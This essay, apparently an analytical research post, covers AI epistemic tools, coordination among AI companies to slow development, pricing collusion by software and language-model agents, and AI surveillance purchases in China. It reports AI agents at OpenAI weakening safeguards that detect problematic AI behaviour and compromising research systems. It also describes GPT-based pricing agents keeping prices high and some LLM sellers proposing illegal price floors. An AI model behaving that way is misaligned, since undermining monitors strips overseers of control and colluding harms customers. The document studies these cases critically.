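One participant in the discussions expected AI reasoning to improve in general as models got better at monitoring their own thinking, for example by noticing when they were unsure. He thought this would help with safety but also make AI more capable, so his reply only partly answers Dai. Another suggested collecting examples of good judgement on unclear questions, or having several existing models check one another's reasoning. The second idea is more promising here, because existing models used together can give better advice without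 anyone training a stronger model.

Another reply was that much of finding out what is true is checking, which involves tracing a claim to its origin, looking at the evidence for it and finding the best arguments against it. Software can often check whether a report contains the figure a minister quoted from it. This reply is a good one for fact-checking, and it suggests that some epistemic tools will improve quickly. But a government could know where every claim came from and still not know how much risk it may impose on future generations.

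### What current AI is good at

The evidence fits the broad pattern fairly well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that AI progress clearly sped up in 2024, when companies released models trained to reason step by step, but warns that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much. The study had too few suitable tests outside programming and mathematics to find out. If Dai is right, this shortage is to be expected, because tests need correct answers just as training does.

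Forecasting is a difficult case for his argument. Answers take weeks or months to arrive, yet the best bots matched Metaculus's professional forecasters this summer after clearly losing to them in early 2025. Slow feedback evidently doesn't prevent progress if the outcome eventually becomes known. But the bots still seemed weaker on conditional questions, which matter more for strategy. If a government sends police to a protest, nobody sees what would have happened if it had sent grain instead, so half of the comparison has no answer to learn from.

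OpenAI's figures also complicate the argument. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes notes the company's warning that researchers may have given the agents different tasks, so better AI may not explain the whole rise. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded at 79% of their work watching training runs for problems but only 25% of their work writing the code that runs finished models for users. Programmers can test at least part of that code, so on the simplest version of Dai's argument, the agents should have done better at writing it. Being able to check an answer seems to help AI improve, but it doesn't make every task easy.

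High-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote for OpenAI's researchers this year, according to the September report. People still chose the research priorities and decided whether to release a system. This fits Dai's view that AI lags in strategy, but it could also be because a plan takes fewer words than the program that carries it out, or because managers prefer to make the large decisions themselves even when an AI could help.

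Evidence on moral advice is much thinner. In a Hong Kong experiment, Teng and colleagues found that chatbots could make people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient. This measures persuasion, not whether the advice was right, which the researchers could have scored only by first settling the moral questions themselves.

Safety research is partly checkable, so it should get some of the same speed-up as other AI research. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety work at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase in any research area the company tracked. OpenAI linked the rise to new staff, people moving from other work and the aftermath of a security incident in July, so much of it seems due to managers' decisions. AI agents sometimes made safety work harder. In October, OpenAI reported that two of them had weakened safeguards for detecting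 problematic AI behaviour.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the AI testing organisation METR that the abilities AI needs for research on AI are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The danger may therefore be getting harder to track, which would keep a society from preparing in proportion to it.

### Whether foresight leads to restraint

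Dai sees a more hopeful possibility, in which a sufficiently good AI strategist concludes that using AI to build ever more powerful AI is too dangerous and helps persuade people to stop. This would require AI companies to let their systems give unwelcome advice, but they have an obvious motive to train their models not to criticise AI development.

People have already reached similar conclusions without an AI strategist. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The same month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,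 called for slower improvements in AI so that work on preventing risks could keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

Anthropic then delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model better against theft and to improve alignment, meaning more reliable control over how the model behaves. According to the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no safety or security incident prompted the delay. The delay is therefore better evidence of foresight than OpenAI's two-week pause in part of its training in the summer, which began after OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research systems. One reader, Roger Dearnaley, noted that Anthropic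 was also moving many researchers from improving AI to safety work.

These decisions show that people who expect danger will sometimes give something up to reduce it. They are weaker evidence about epistemic tools, because the employees and executives seem to have become worried by watching AI improve at work. It is unclear whether a forecast would have the same effect on a minister who had never seen the systems.

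The delay may also have gained very little time. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modeled the six-week delay and estimated that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, so its staff could keep finding improvements to use when the main training began.

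If each month of preparation lowers risk by two points, as in the worked example, a delay of two and a half days still lowers it by about 0.17 points. The extra security and alignment work may also help, a benefit that a count of days leaves out. But a forecasting tool that brought dangerous AI half a month closer would cancel the time gained from six such delays.

### Early warnings and the founding of AI companies

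Warnings about AI have also encouraged people to build it. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and a year later named AI as his greatest worry for the century. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a conference run by the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to warn that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May, in an email later released in a lawsuit, he told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI and that it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. Altman later said that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI and had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up advanced AI.

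Anthropic has a similar history. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he was working on AI's risks by 2016 and wondered whether he should be in the field. He decided that the size of the risk depended on who built AI and how. He thought a careful company could develop safety methods for others to copy, and could make rivals more responsible by competing with them for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice.

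A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. That is hard to check because nobody can observe what other companies would have done without Anthropic. They might have had less competition and moved more slowly, or they might have moved just as fast with weaker safeguards.

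The same warnings also led people to start research on AI safety and, years later, helped produce the employees' letter, so warnings don't always backfire. But the history does raise a problem for Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's point that anyone can speed up a protective technology without permission. A worried founder can also start an AI company without permission, but can't slow down every other company. The easiest response to a convincing forecast of powerful AI may therefore be to build that AI first.

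### Why one company's caution may not slow a race

Suppose the leading company will develop dangerous AI in 12 months and its closest rival in 15. If the leader stops all relevant work for two months, dangerous AI arrives two months later. If it stops for six, dangerous AI arrives only three months later, because the rival develops it first. The leader can't delay dangerous AI by more than the length of its lead, and a pause by the second-place company causes no direct delay. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

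This calculation leaves out imitation. Rivals that learn from the leader's published work and products may slow down when the leader does, and they may copy its safety practices, as Amodei hopes. But a rival that sees a chance to take the lead might speed up instead.

Whether a company should wait depends on what it expects others to do. Suppose two companies each choose whether to wait for better safety methods or race ahead. The table gives the value of each result to the first company, and the second company's position is the same.

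| First company's choice | Second company waits | Second company races |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 10 | 0 |
| Races | 7 | 4 |

Both companies do best if both wait, but a company that waits alone gets the worst result. If the first company thinks its rival will wait with probability q, waiting is worth 10q and racing is worth 7q + 4(1 − q). It should wait only if q is above 4/7, or about 57%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to chase hares alone.

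Now suppose each company thinks that racing ahead of a patient rival is worth 12 instead of 7. Each will then race whatever the other does, even though both would be better off waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A forecaster could help by convincing both companies that winning with an unsafe AI is worth less than they think. If that lowered the 12 to 7, each would have a reason to wait, provided it trusted the other enough to do the same.

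The forecaster has to convince both companies. One writer on AI advisers worries that groups will get different advice about the danger from different models, so some will become cautious while others press on. If the second company still believes, because of bad advice, that winning alone is worth 12, it will race. The first company will race too, because 4 is better than 0, even though it got an accurate forecast of the danger.

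### What agreements would add

An agreement can raise q by giving each company a reason to believe that the others will wait. To do that, it needs a way to detect cheating and must cover enough of the work. OpenAI's experience this summer shows how easily research can move around a narrow restriction. On 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted the model to more secure research systems. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved enough work to other models to offset about 85% of the fall.

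Amodei's proposal for new laws includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland's estimates suggest that such waits would have a larger effect than the single training delay if they applied throughout a period of rapid AI progress. These estimates are all medians with wide uncertainty.

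| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

A waiting period has a larger effect because it interrupts the process each time one model helps to build the next. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland also favours limits on the total computing power companies may use for AI research. Companies could not get around such a limit by moving chips from one model to another, so it would address the kind of substitution that OpenAI saw.

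Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much an American slowdown could achieve. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely, in which case a lead of 6 to 12 months over China is far too short. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety, but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He believes the risks can become very small if people make the right choices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei mostly asserts this optimism rather than arguing for it.

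For an agreement between countries, negotiation and inspection tools might be worth more than better forecasts. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think negotiation tools have little to do with the research that makes AI more capable, so they should cost almost no preparation time. Suppose such tools raised the chance of an agreement that delays dangerous AI by four months by five percentage points. The expected gain would be about six days, at least twice what Anthropic's training delay may achieve. Better computer security would help too, since a country has less reason to wait if its rival can steal the leading model and catch up overnight. (An agreement among companies can also harm people outside it, so the terms matter as well as the delay.)

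Tools that support caution would have to be ready in time. AI companies have good commercial reasons to improve agents that write research code, and they can test the code every day. There is much less money in building an AI inspector that the US and Chinese governments would both allow into their laboratories, and neither government can test one properly without letting it in.

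## When better coordination harms those left out

A negotiation tool that helps AI companies agree to slow down could also help them fix prices. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) urges AI researchers to work on helping people and machines cooperate, but it also describes how success could do harm. It defines cooperation as finding ways for the people or machines involved to improve their joint welfare, which leaves out the welfare of everyone else.

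### Exclusion, collusion and coercion

Sometimes a group that cooperates well takes more from people outside it. Criminals on hidden websites pay each other in cryptocurrency and build reputations for reliability, much as sellers do on eBay. Greater trust among them makes things worse for their victims. Dafoe and colleagues also mention rent-seeking, which means trying to take wealth from others instead of creating it. For example, sugar growers may cooperate to lobby for a tariff that shoppers end up paying for. Between countries, a nation whose people cooperate well may become more dangerous to its rivals.

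Collusion is cooperation between people whom society wants to compete. Students who share answers in an exam all get better marks, and an author who bribes a journal's reviewer gets a paper published, but other people can no longer rely on the marks or the review. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of a course for new researchers, acknowledges that there is no clear technical distinction between cooperation and collusion. Two bakeries might use the same coordination software to divide up their deliveries or their customers. To tell which use is harmful, one has to look at how each affects the people who buy bread.

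Coercion, or getting something through threats or force, uses many of the same skills as cooperation. A negotiator who understands what the other side needs can use that knowledge to find a good deal or to work out what the other side most fears losing. The ability to make binding commitments makes both promises and threats more credible. Suppose a large company could ruin a small rival with lawsuits, at a cost of 1 to itself and 10 to the rival. The rival can ignore the threat as long as the company is free to back down, because suing would lose the company money. But if the company hands the decision to an AI agent that it can't call off, the rival should pay anything up to 10 to be left alone.

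Threats also make much useful cooperation possible. People sign contracts because a court can punish whoever breaks them. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that commitments several parties make together, as in a contract, may favour cooperation more than commitments one party makes alone. Allowing only joint commitments would rule out the company's threat, since the rival would never have agreed to it. It wouldn't protect outsiders, because cartel members also make their commitments together.

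### A bargain among three towns

Towns A and B lie upstream of town C and can build a dam together. The dam would be worth 3 to each of them, but C would lose 10 because its fields would dry out. All three could instead build a smaller dam that releases water in the dry months, which would be worth 2 to each.

| Outcome | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can coordinate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
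| A and B build the large dam | 3 | 3 | −10 | −4 |
| All three build the small dam | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| All three build it and C pays 1.5 to each of the others | 3.5 | 3.5 | −1 | 6 |

A and B prefer the large dam, so C has to pay them to accept the small one. If C pays each of them 1.5, the total welfare of the three towns is 6 higher than if nobody could coordinate. But C is worse off than before, even though it took part in the negotiations and agreed to the result.

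A brilliant AI negotiator could bring C close to 0 but no higher. A and B can get 6 between them without C, and the small dam is worth only 6 in total, so they have no reason to accept a deal that leaves anything for C. C would have to pay each of them at least 1, which would leave it with 0. It would be willing to pay each of them up to 6, at which point it would be no better off than with the large dam.

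A legal right to the river would help C much more. If A and B needed C's consent to build the large dam, they couldn't threaten to build it, and C could refuse any deal that left it worse off than before. So whether coordination tools help the weaker party may depend more on its existing rights than on its access to the tools.

C could at least pay to prevent the worst outcome, but future people can't. Someone born in 2150 has nothing to offer a government deciding today how much to spend on storing nuclear waste safely. Farmed animals can't negotiate with a meat company, and villagers with no access to the tools may not learn about the dam until the river drops. In each case, the stronger parties gain 3 each and the total is −4.

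Other people can speak for those who are absent. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can make recommendations to public bodies but can't veto their decisions. An AI delegate could also represent hens or the people of 2150. Someone would have to decide what it should ask for, and the other parties could ignore it unless the law gave it some power over the outcome.

### Experiments on ability and cooperation

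Tools that help people reason could make them better at cooperating even if nobody designed the tools for that. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, divided people into groups that scored higher or lower on an intelligence test but were otherwise very similar. The members then played games in which they could profit by cooperating repeatedly. In the long run, the higher-scoring groups cooperated much more. The difference was large when people had to resist a quick gain to avoid a bigger loss later. Agreeable and conscientious groups also cooperated more, but only for a while.

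In these games, the ability to think ahead did more for lasting cooperation than good character did. That is encouraging for people who build reasoning tools, although consulting an AI adviser is different from scoring well on a test. It also matters whether both sides have the ability. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because higher-scoring players trusted lower-scoring partners less. In another game, where players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the higher-scoring players tried to force the outcome they liked best. People who knew they had a better AI adviser than their neighbour might behave the same way.

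Nobody outside these games could be harmed. A 2008 experiment by Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv used two groups of three people and let members of one group harm the other. Each person could keep tokens worth 2 apiece or put them in either of two pools. A token in the first pool paid 1 to every member of the giver's group. A token in the second did the same but also took 1 from every member of the other group. People who gave tokens away mostly chose the first pool, which suggests they wanted to help their own group and had little wish to hurt the other one.

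When groups compete for a single prize, each group's spending hurts the other's chances. In 2010 Klaus Abbink and colleagues reported an experiment in which two groups could spend money, which they would not get back, to improve their chances of winning. The groups spent far more than game theory predicts, and they spent even more when members of the same group could punish each other. Punishment often helps a group finish a shared project, but here it led both groups to waste more money fighting each other.

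*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes research by Han, Huffman and Liu on how human managers set prices. Managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high. Those with lower skills preferred to undercut competitors, because they overestimated the gains. They charged less, got into more price wars and made less profit. Customers therefore got a better deal from the less skilled managers.

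### Pricing software

Software may already be having a similar effect on the price of petrol. From 2017, German petrol stations could easily buy pricing software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had bought it from sudden changes in how each station set prices. A station might buy the software because its local market is changing, which would make it hard to tell what caused a rise in profits. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on decisions by the brands' headquarters, which depend less on conditions around any one station.

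In a 2020 working paper on this research, Assad reports that the software raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, by 9%, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where there were exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software but didn't change if only one did. A 28% rise would add about 2 cents to a margin of 8 cents a litre, which few drivers would notice. If the software had only helped stations judge what drivers would pay, a station with no competitors should have gained from it as well. The results suggest that the two stations competed less when software set their prices than when people did. The evidence is indirect, since it depends on correctly guessing which stations used the software.

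#### Language models that set prices

Older pricing programs needed long training before they learned to keep prices high. Fish and colleagues tested whether language models would keep prices high without such training. In their main experiment, two firms sold similar products that each cost 1 to make. Each firm had its own agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, which set its price for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote itself notes for the next round. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit. They couldn't message each other, and nobody told them that their rival was a computer.

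The competitive price in this market is about 1.47, at which each firm sells about 47 units a round and earns about 22. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93, and each firm would sell only 36 units but earn 34. If both firms charge the monopoly price, either can earn about 41 for one round by cutting its own price to 1.66. But if the other firm then returns to the competitive price and both stay there, each earns 22 a round. The firm that cut its price gains 7 in the first round and loses 12 in every later one. The higher-scoring groups were good at this kind of choice between a quick gain and a later loss.

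The agents usually charged more than the competitive price. They charged the most when their instructions included a reminder not to undermine profitability, and their combined profits were then close to a monopolist's. They charged less when they were told that a firm usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. Looking for the agents' reasons, Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences about price wars in the agents' notes, 221 of which were closer to expressing a wish to avoid one than a wish to start one. They then reran the experiment from earlier points, replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent chose substantially higher prices, so the notes seem to have influenced its decisions. The main findings also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

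These results held less well when *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model. With the reminder about profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the other instructions, the average price was slightly below the competitive price. The danger therefore seems to depend a good deal on the model and on a few words in its instructions, which managers might choose without thinking about collusion.

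Agents that can talk to each other may collude openly. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* found in 2024 that AI agents selling several goods divided the markets among themselves. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a simulated auction with three buyers and three sellers, all of them AI models from 2025 or earlier. Each had instructions to maximise its profit and could send private messages, but the instructions didn't suggest a use for them. Some sellers proposed minimum prices or took turns winning. OpenAI's o3 model then read the records and scored the conduct from 0 to 10 for illegality. Grok 4's conduct scored 7 or more in 75% of its games, Claude Opus 4's in 36% and GPT-4o's in 23%.

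These percentages depend on the judgement of one model, o3, which was also among the models being judged. The instructions described each agent as a mere execution algorithm and said that another system handled risk checks. A firm that told its agents to obey competition law might see far fewer attempts at illegal deals. But the experiment does show that an agent can be completely loyal to its client and seek such deals because they are profitable.

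#### The RealPage case

The best-known dispute about pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that the recommendations relied on confidential information from competing landlords, and that the software had features designed to limit rent cuts. It also said that RealPage hosted meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information. If so, landlords could keep their rents in line with each other by all giving RealPage their data and following its recommendations. RealPage denied wrongdoing and argued that its use of the data had lowered rents, according to Rico (2025).

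RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting fault, and a federal judge approved the deal the following May (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The software may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, though RealPage can still train its models on such data if the data are at least a year old. The company also has to change the features that limited rent cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor.

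Renters had meanwhile sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers. According to Multifamily Dive, a first group of 26 settlements in October 2025 came to more than $141.8 million, and 11 landlords agreed to pay another $218 million in May 2026. The court has now approved the settlements, which total nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The landlords also deny wrongdoing, and the court never decided who was right, so the case doesn't prove that the software raised rents. But the landlords chose to pay a large sum to avoid a trial, and the Justice Department thought the software needed changing.

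### Whether victims can use the same tools

The main reply to these concerns is that renters and customers can also use AI to organise. Dafoe and colleagues propose more generally that large and widely shared improvements in people's ability to cooperate tend to make the world better off, and they give three arguments.

The first argument is that cooperation always benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is only a side effect. If everyone gets better at cooperating, the direct benefits will often exceed that harm. This is plausible for most everyday cooperation, but the upstream towns' large dam shows that the harm can outweigh the benefits.

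They also argue that improvements in coercion tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons, while improvements in cooperation add up. But the canceling out depends on both sides improving. C's negotiator can't cancel out the advantage that A and B have from living upstream, and future people don't have a negotiator.

The third argument is that large cooperative groups seem to have done better historically than small parasitic ones, since tribes gave way to cities and cities to nations. But a large cooperative group can still harm outsiders. The Atlantic slave trade depended for more than three centuries on cooperation between investors, insurers, ships' crews and planters in several countries.

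#### Detecting collusion

Better detection of collusion is probably the most practical help AI can offer its victims. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, review how authorities catch people who collude and ask which methods would work on AI agents. Researchers have trained software to recognise rigged bids for public contracts from patterns such as companies taking turns to win. In one study, software trained on cases in one country worked well in others.

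People still need to check such software's results. If 20 of 1,000 contracts are rigged, a program that catches 80% of the rigged ones and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones will flag 16 rigged contracts and 98 honest ones. Its flags are far too inaccurate to justify a conviction, but an investigator can examine 114 contracts much more closely than 1,000.

Authorities also offer immunity to the first cartel member who confesses, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a cartel to the European Commission, which fined other members 2.93 billion euros. Idowu and colleagues suggest offering AI agents a similar reward for reporting each other. Punishing the agents would be harder, because a developer can make a slightly different copy of an agent to escape its bad reputation.

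Garra tested three remedies on the pricing agents. The table shows results for the instructions that had led to higher prices, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Average price on this scale | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| A warning that someone is monitoring the market | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| A penalty that grows with overcharging | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
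| A third seller with random prices | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty worked even though the agents didn't know the rule behind it and saw only that their profits had fallen. The third seller had the largest effect, although it set its prices at random around the old competitive level and wasn't trying to undercut anyone. (The last row uses a new competitive price, because a third seller changes the market.) These results are tentative because they come from one AI model and only seven runs of each kind. But they fit what happened in France in 2012, when a fourth mobile phone company entered the market. The three existing companies had avoided offering cheap plans, and each soon launched a low-cost brand.

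Detection doesn't help if the conduct is legal. American law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, but generally not from watching each other and independently deciding to keep prices high. The agents in the main experiment by Fish and colleagues never communicated, so it is unclear whether firms that used them would have broken the law, even though their customers would have overpaid.

#### Why small groups often organise first

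The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few people with a lot at stake often organise before a large number who each have a little at stake. Suppose ten landlords have 100,000 tenants between them and could raise every tenant's rent by 200 a year if they acted together, and that organising either side costs 500,000. Each landlord would gain 2 million a year, while each tenant would lose 200.

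Any one landlord would come out ahead even after paying the whole cost alone. The tenants could defeat the increase for only 5 each, but a tenant who pays nothing benefits just as much if the campaign succeeds, and she knows her 5 is very unlikely to make the difference. If enough tenants think like this, the campaign never starts. The landlords are less likely to have this problem, because in a group of ten everyone notices who hasn't paid.

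AI tools that make organising cheaper for everyone may not change who organises first. If they cut the cost by 99%, from 500,000 to 5,000, the landlords will find it even easier to organise, but no tenant will spend 5,000 to save 200. The cost would have to fall below 200 before one tenant had a financial reason to organise for everybody. Tenants could instead make pledges that take effect only if enough people sign up, so nobody would risk wasting money on a failed campaign. If 20,000 tenants signed up, each would pay 25 towards the original 500,000. A tenant might still not sign, hoping that 20,000 others will.

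Large groups do sometimes organise. Campaigns against slavery and for women's right to vote attracted many people who weren't calculating what they would personally gain. Governments can also change what people gain by acting. In the United States, a few people can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and lawyers take these cases because they usually get a share of any money recovered.

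Renters used this method in the RealPage case. The first lawsuits came in late 2022, and the court approved the settlement money in October 2026. The settlements cover people who paid rent from October 2018 onwards, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. If the renters' allegations were right, some of them waited eight years to recover part of what they had overpaid. AI tools might have helped them notice sooner, but the landlords had their software from the start.

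### The lawsuit over slowing down AI

A dispute between AI companies and their customers shows how hard it can be to tell a cartel from cooperation that serves the public. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, hoping to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that will give customers less for their money, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Competition normally pushes companies to improve their chatbots quickly, and rivals who agree to improve them more slowly restrict what customers can buy.

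Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the companies needn't wait for one before starting work. The subscribers say they object to a private deal, not to the companies asking for an exemption or new laws. Their lead lawyer shares the companies' stated fear but draws the opposite conclusion about who should act on it. He thinks AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies control safety through self-serving agreements.

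The subscribers are also among the people a slowdown is supposed to protect. Suppose one loses $60 worth of improvements in a year, and we value her life at $10 million, close to the figure American regulators use. If the slowdown reduces her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, the extra safety is worth $100 to her and she gains overall. If it reduces the chance by only 1 in a million, the safety is worth $10 and she loses. The companies might save the same amount on computing in both cases, so we can't tell from their profit whether the slowdown harms her.

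Courts have been wary of letting competitors make this judgement themselves. In 1978, a society of engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing before the US Supreme Court that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument because competition law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and only Congress can make exceptions. The AI companies could reply that their case is different, since they want to slow down dangerous research and haven't proposed to fix prices.

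Coordinating in public may not do much to protect those left out. The European Commission once found that container shipping companies were using public announcements to signal future price rises to each other, and made them stop. Openness lets outsiders object to an agreement, but it also lets competitors check that everyone is keeping to it.

A slowdown that covered only the riskiest training, and left the companies free to compete on price and everything else, would be easier to defend as a safety measure. One that also stopped smaller companies from catching up would look more like a cartel. Requiring a regulator's approval would give subscribers and the wider public some say in the terms, much as a right to the river would help town C. But President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation. If the government won't set a pace and the companies aren't allowed to agree on one, the race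 will continue, and many of the people it endangers will have no say in that either.

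## Who gets the tools and what they use them for

Landlords in the RealPage case had pricing software for years before renters recovered any money. Tools that would do good if everyone gained equally may do harm if people with selfish or harmful aims usually get them sooner or gain more from them. The covariance in the model of a society measures how much people's gains depend on their aims.

### Why some users gain more

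Money matters more as AI takes over software development. Forethought expects computing power to replace development work as a main constraint on building good epistemic tools. Today, a misinformation tracker needs editors with good judgement and people who know the subject, and responsible organisations tend to have more of both. But anyone with enough money can buy computing power. A propaganda ministry that could not recruit good editors might pay for AI agents to build a tracker that looks just as professional.

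Even with enough money, developers need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and users have to trust the result. But Forethought worries that a mediocre tool could win people's trust by being released early, then keep it by recommending itself over its rivals.

*The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) estimates that the United States and China have 90% of the world's computing power. Governments and companies elsewhere can rent it, but the owners can raise the price or cut them off.

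Private data can make the same model more useful to one customer than to another. In the bread-price case, an interior ministry could give the forecaster phone records, arrest files and informers' reports, and might learn from the phone records who was planning to march. The relief agency might have only the news and its clinics' counts of underfed children, which would help it predict hunger.

Some users also get new models early. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) predicts that AI companies and governments will have a big advantage when very powerful AI first appears, because they will have the newest models and methods. The value of a head start depends on the use. A hospital that gets a planning tool three months late loses three months of benefit, but a political party that gets a campaign tool the day after an election may have to wait four years for the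 next one.

Commercial demand favours tools whose benefits go to one buyer over tools whose benefits are spread across many people. Suppose better forecasts would earn a trading firm an extra 10 million a year, while a better decision about flood defences would save each of a town's 50,000 residents 200 a year, also 10 million in total. The firm will pay up to 10 million for its forecaster. The residents, like tenants facing a rent rise, have trouble organising, so they probably won't pay for a deliberation tool. A developer who can build only one will probably build the forecaster. Forethought thinks investors are probably already keen enough on forecasting, and wants AI companies, governments and philanthropists to take more interest in epistemic tools generally.

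An early advantage can also grow. People with the best tools can use what they learn to gain money or political office, then buy better tools. If two investors each start with $100, and better forecasts let one earn 10% a year while the other earns 5%, the first will have about $259 after ten years and the second about $163.

These advantages mostly go to people who are already powerful, whether their aims are good or bad, so the effect depends on who holds power. In the hypothetical country, the elected government has the most power and the best aims. If the government and the militia swapped shares of power, the country's average alignment would fall from +0.07 to −0.29, and the tools would do harm even if everyone gained equally.

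### Counting users and measuring gains

Whether harmful users gain more depends on how much each user's decisions improve, which is much harder to measure than sales. The civic group Bright Line Watch publishes AI forecasts about American democracy, using the same kind of tool as banks and ministries, but such examples don't show who gains most. Neither would a complete list of customers. If 900 charities and 100 police forces subscribed to a forecaster, the police could still gain more overall by planning every patrol around it while the charities read one forecast a month.

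A good test would give an AI forecasting tool to half of a group of similar agencies, chosen at random, and compare the two halves' decisions a year later. Health departments might agree to this. A secret police force wouldn't, and intelligence agencies and companies in the middle of a negotiation also have good reasons to hide what tools they use.

Surveillance equipment is easier to study because governments often publish their contracts and companies advertise their sales. These records show how governments behave when they can buy AI that helps them control people, although surveillance equipment differs from AI tools for forecasting or mediation.

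### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinese police used facial recognition. The researchers identified 9,267 local protests, political demands and threats from news reports between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts and found about 28,000 between AI companies and police or other security agencies.

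Police bought more of this AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, AI purchases in the next three months rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

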